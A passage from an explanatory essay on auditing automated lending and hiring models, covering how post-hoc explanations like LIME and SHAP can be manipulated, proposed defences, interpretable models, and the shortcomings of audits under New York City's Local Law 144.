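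A valid proof shows that the bank did the calculation correctly, not that the explanation is adequate. The toy lender could commit to a model that rewards northern addresses and send a valid proof with a LIME explanation that never mentions the group. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent a company from training a model whose explanations look innocent. Preventing this would require a further proof about how the company trained the model.

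### More robust explanation methods

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real applicant. The model's outputs for these cases can be a poor guide to its decisions about real people.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a defence that compares a model's answers to artificial cases with its answers to real ones. The auditor first collects real cases and the model's answers to them. For each artificial case, a program then finds the most similar real cases and flags the artificial one as suspicious if the model's answer to it is very different. The auditor can use the flags to correct the explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer report that the defence detected deliberate concealment on real data sets and exposed the concealed inputs.

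The auditor needs a good sample of real cases that the provider didn't select. Members of a small group may have few close neighbours in the sample, which would make the comparison less reliable for them. Other defences also have drawbacks. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, one version of SHAP compares each person only with similar people, but it is unclear whether this version keeps the mathematical properties that make SHAP attractive. A modified version of LIME needs experts to write rules describing realistic cases and can't handle continuous data.

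In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each input's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined explanations were harder to manipulate in their test on criminal records, but they concede they couldn't compare the combination fairly with either method alone. They also didn't show that it explains ordinary models well. The products don't add up to the model's score, so an applicant would struggle to interpret them.

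The best of these defences can make an auditor more confident that an explanation reflects how the model treats realistic applicants. They don't determine which group an applicant should be compared with or which of several true reasons the explanation should give.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, a critic of post-hoc explanations, has argued that providers should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. If the model itself is the explanation, the explanation can't misrepresent it. Rudin also disputes that such models are much less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data such as income and years in a job.

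This has some support from comparisons that Bordt and colleagues made for another purpose. On a diabetes data set, a simple linear model and a forest of decision trees performed about equally well and agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions. On breast cancer data, the same two kinds of model had similarly low error rates.

In the bail experiment, nearly all the law students who saw the model's actual rules rejected it, which suggests that reading a model can protect people from a misleading explanation. Anyone who reads the toy lender's rule will notice the 12 points for group membership without guessing which pairs to test.

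The usual reply is that even a small loss of accuracy matters. A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year would make 2,000 more mistakes if its accuracy fell by two percentage points. The diabetes and cancer comparisons come from medicine, and a lender with a thousand inputs might lose more accuracy by switching to a simple model. Each lender can measure the loss by training both kinds of model on its own data. But if a regulator allowed complex models only where they were clearly more accurate, lenders would have a reason to put less effort into the simple model, so an independent team would have to build it.

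Readability can also become a formality. A weighted sum with a thousand inputs is simple in form, but nobody can take it in. A short rule that rewards northern addresses is easy to read, but a reader can't tell whom it favors without knowing who lives in the north. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, and recommend them where society is unwilling to give providers any discretion, but they know of no research testing such models in adversarial settings.

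### Standard audits under New York's hiring law

Regulators can also take some choices away from providers by prescribing what an audit must measure, as New York City has done for hiring. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The audits examine outcomes rather than explanations, which is close to what Bordt and colleagues recommend.

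The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, though this is only a rule of thumb. New York requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

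Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. Employers and their suppliers evidently publish unflattering figures, perhaps partly because the law doesn't penalise them for a low ratio.

The figure of 53 per cent makes the tools look worse than the individual ratios do. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 reports containing 386 ratios, or about 30 per report. Of these ratios, 96 per cent were above 0.8. If the low ratios were scattered among the reports at random, about 71 per cent of reports would contain at least one. A single low ratio may therefore reflect chance in a small group, so an auditor needs to know how many people it is based on.

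Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the audit leaves out another 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If they were all women and none advanced, the rate for women would be 45 of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like these. The figure was 28 per cent if the missing applicants came from each group in the same proportions as the others.

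Many audits also reveal little about the employer that publishes them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The tool may work differently for those applicants, especially if the employer sets a different passing score. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In some cases, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator instead of using the tool, so the test couldn't detect bias in the tool.

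A prescribed measure can itself be flawed. For tools that give candidates a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, they could all be men. Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, so they have a commercial interest in how the city measures bias, but the example doesn't depend on trusting them.

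*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also largely leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes fixed audit criteria that also cover the employer's governance and risk assessment, arguing that statistics alone don't capture the harm a biased tool can do. Broader criteria would make audits more informative, but an employer can produce a satisfactory policy document more easily than a satisfactory impact ratio.

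Auditors and their clients sometimes claimed much more than the figures supported. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. An employer can choose its auditor and may prefer a lenient one. Employers may also have stopped using the tools that failed, in which case the law would have worked with no public record of it.

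*Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to job applicants from only 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that published no audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has concluded that its recruiters still make the decisions.

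The city could investigate, but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticized, among other things, poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible department has since become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner and has more money and staff.

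Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to require that audits follow a standard format and be collected in one public place. They also want the laws to require employers to keep old audits, which some had overwritten. These changes would cost little and let outsiders compare a tool's results from year to year. To find employers that wrongly claim an exemption, the city would also need to know which tools each employer uses and how much its recruiters rely on them.
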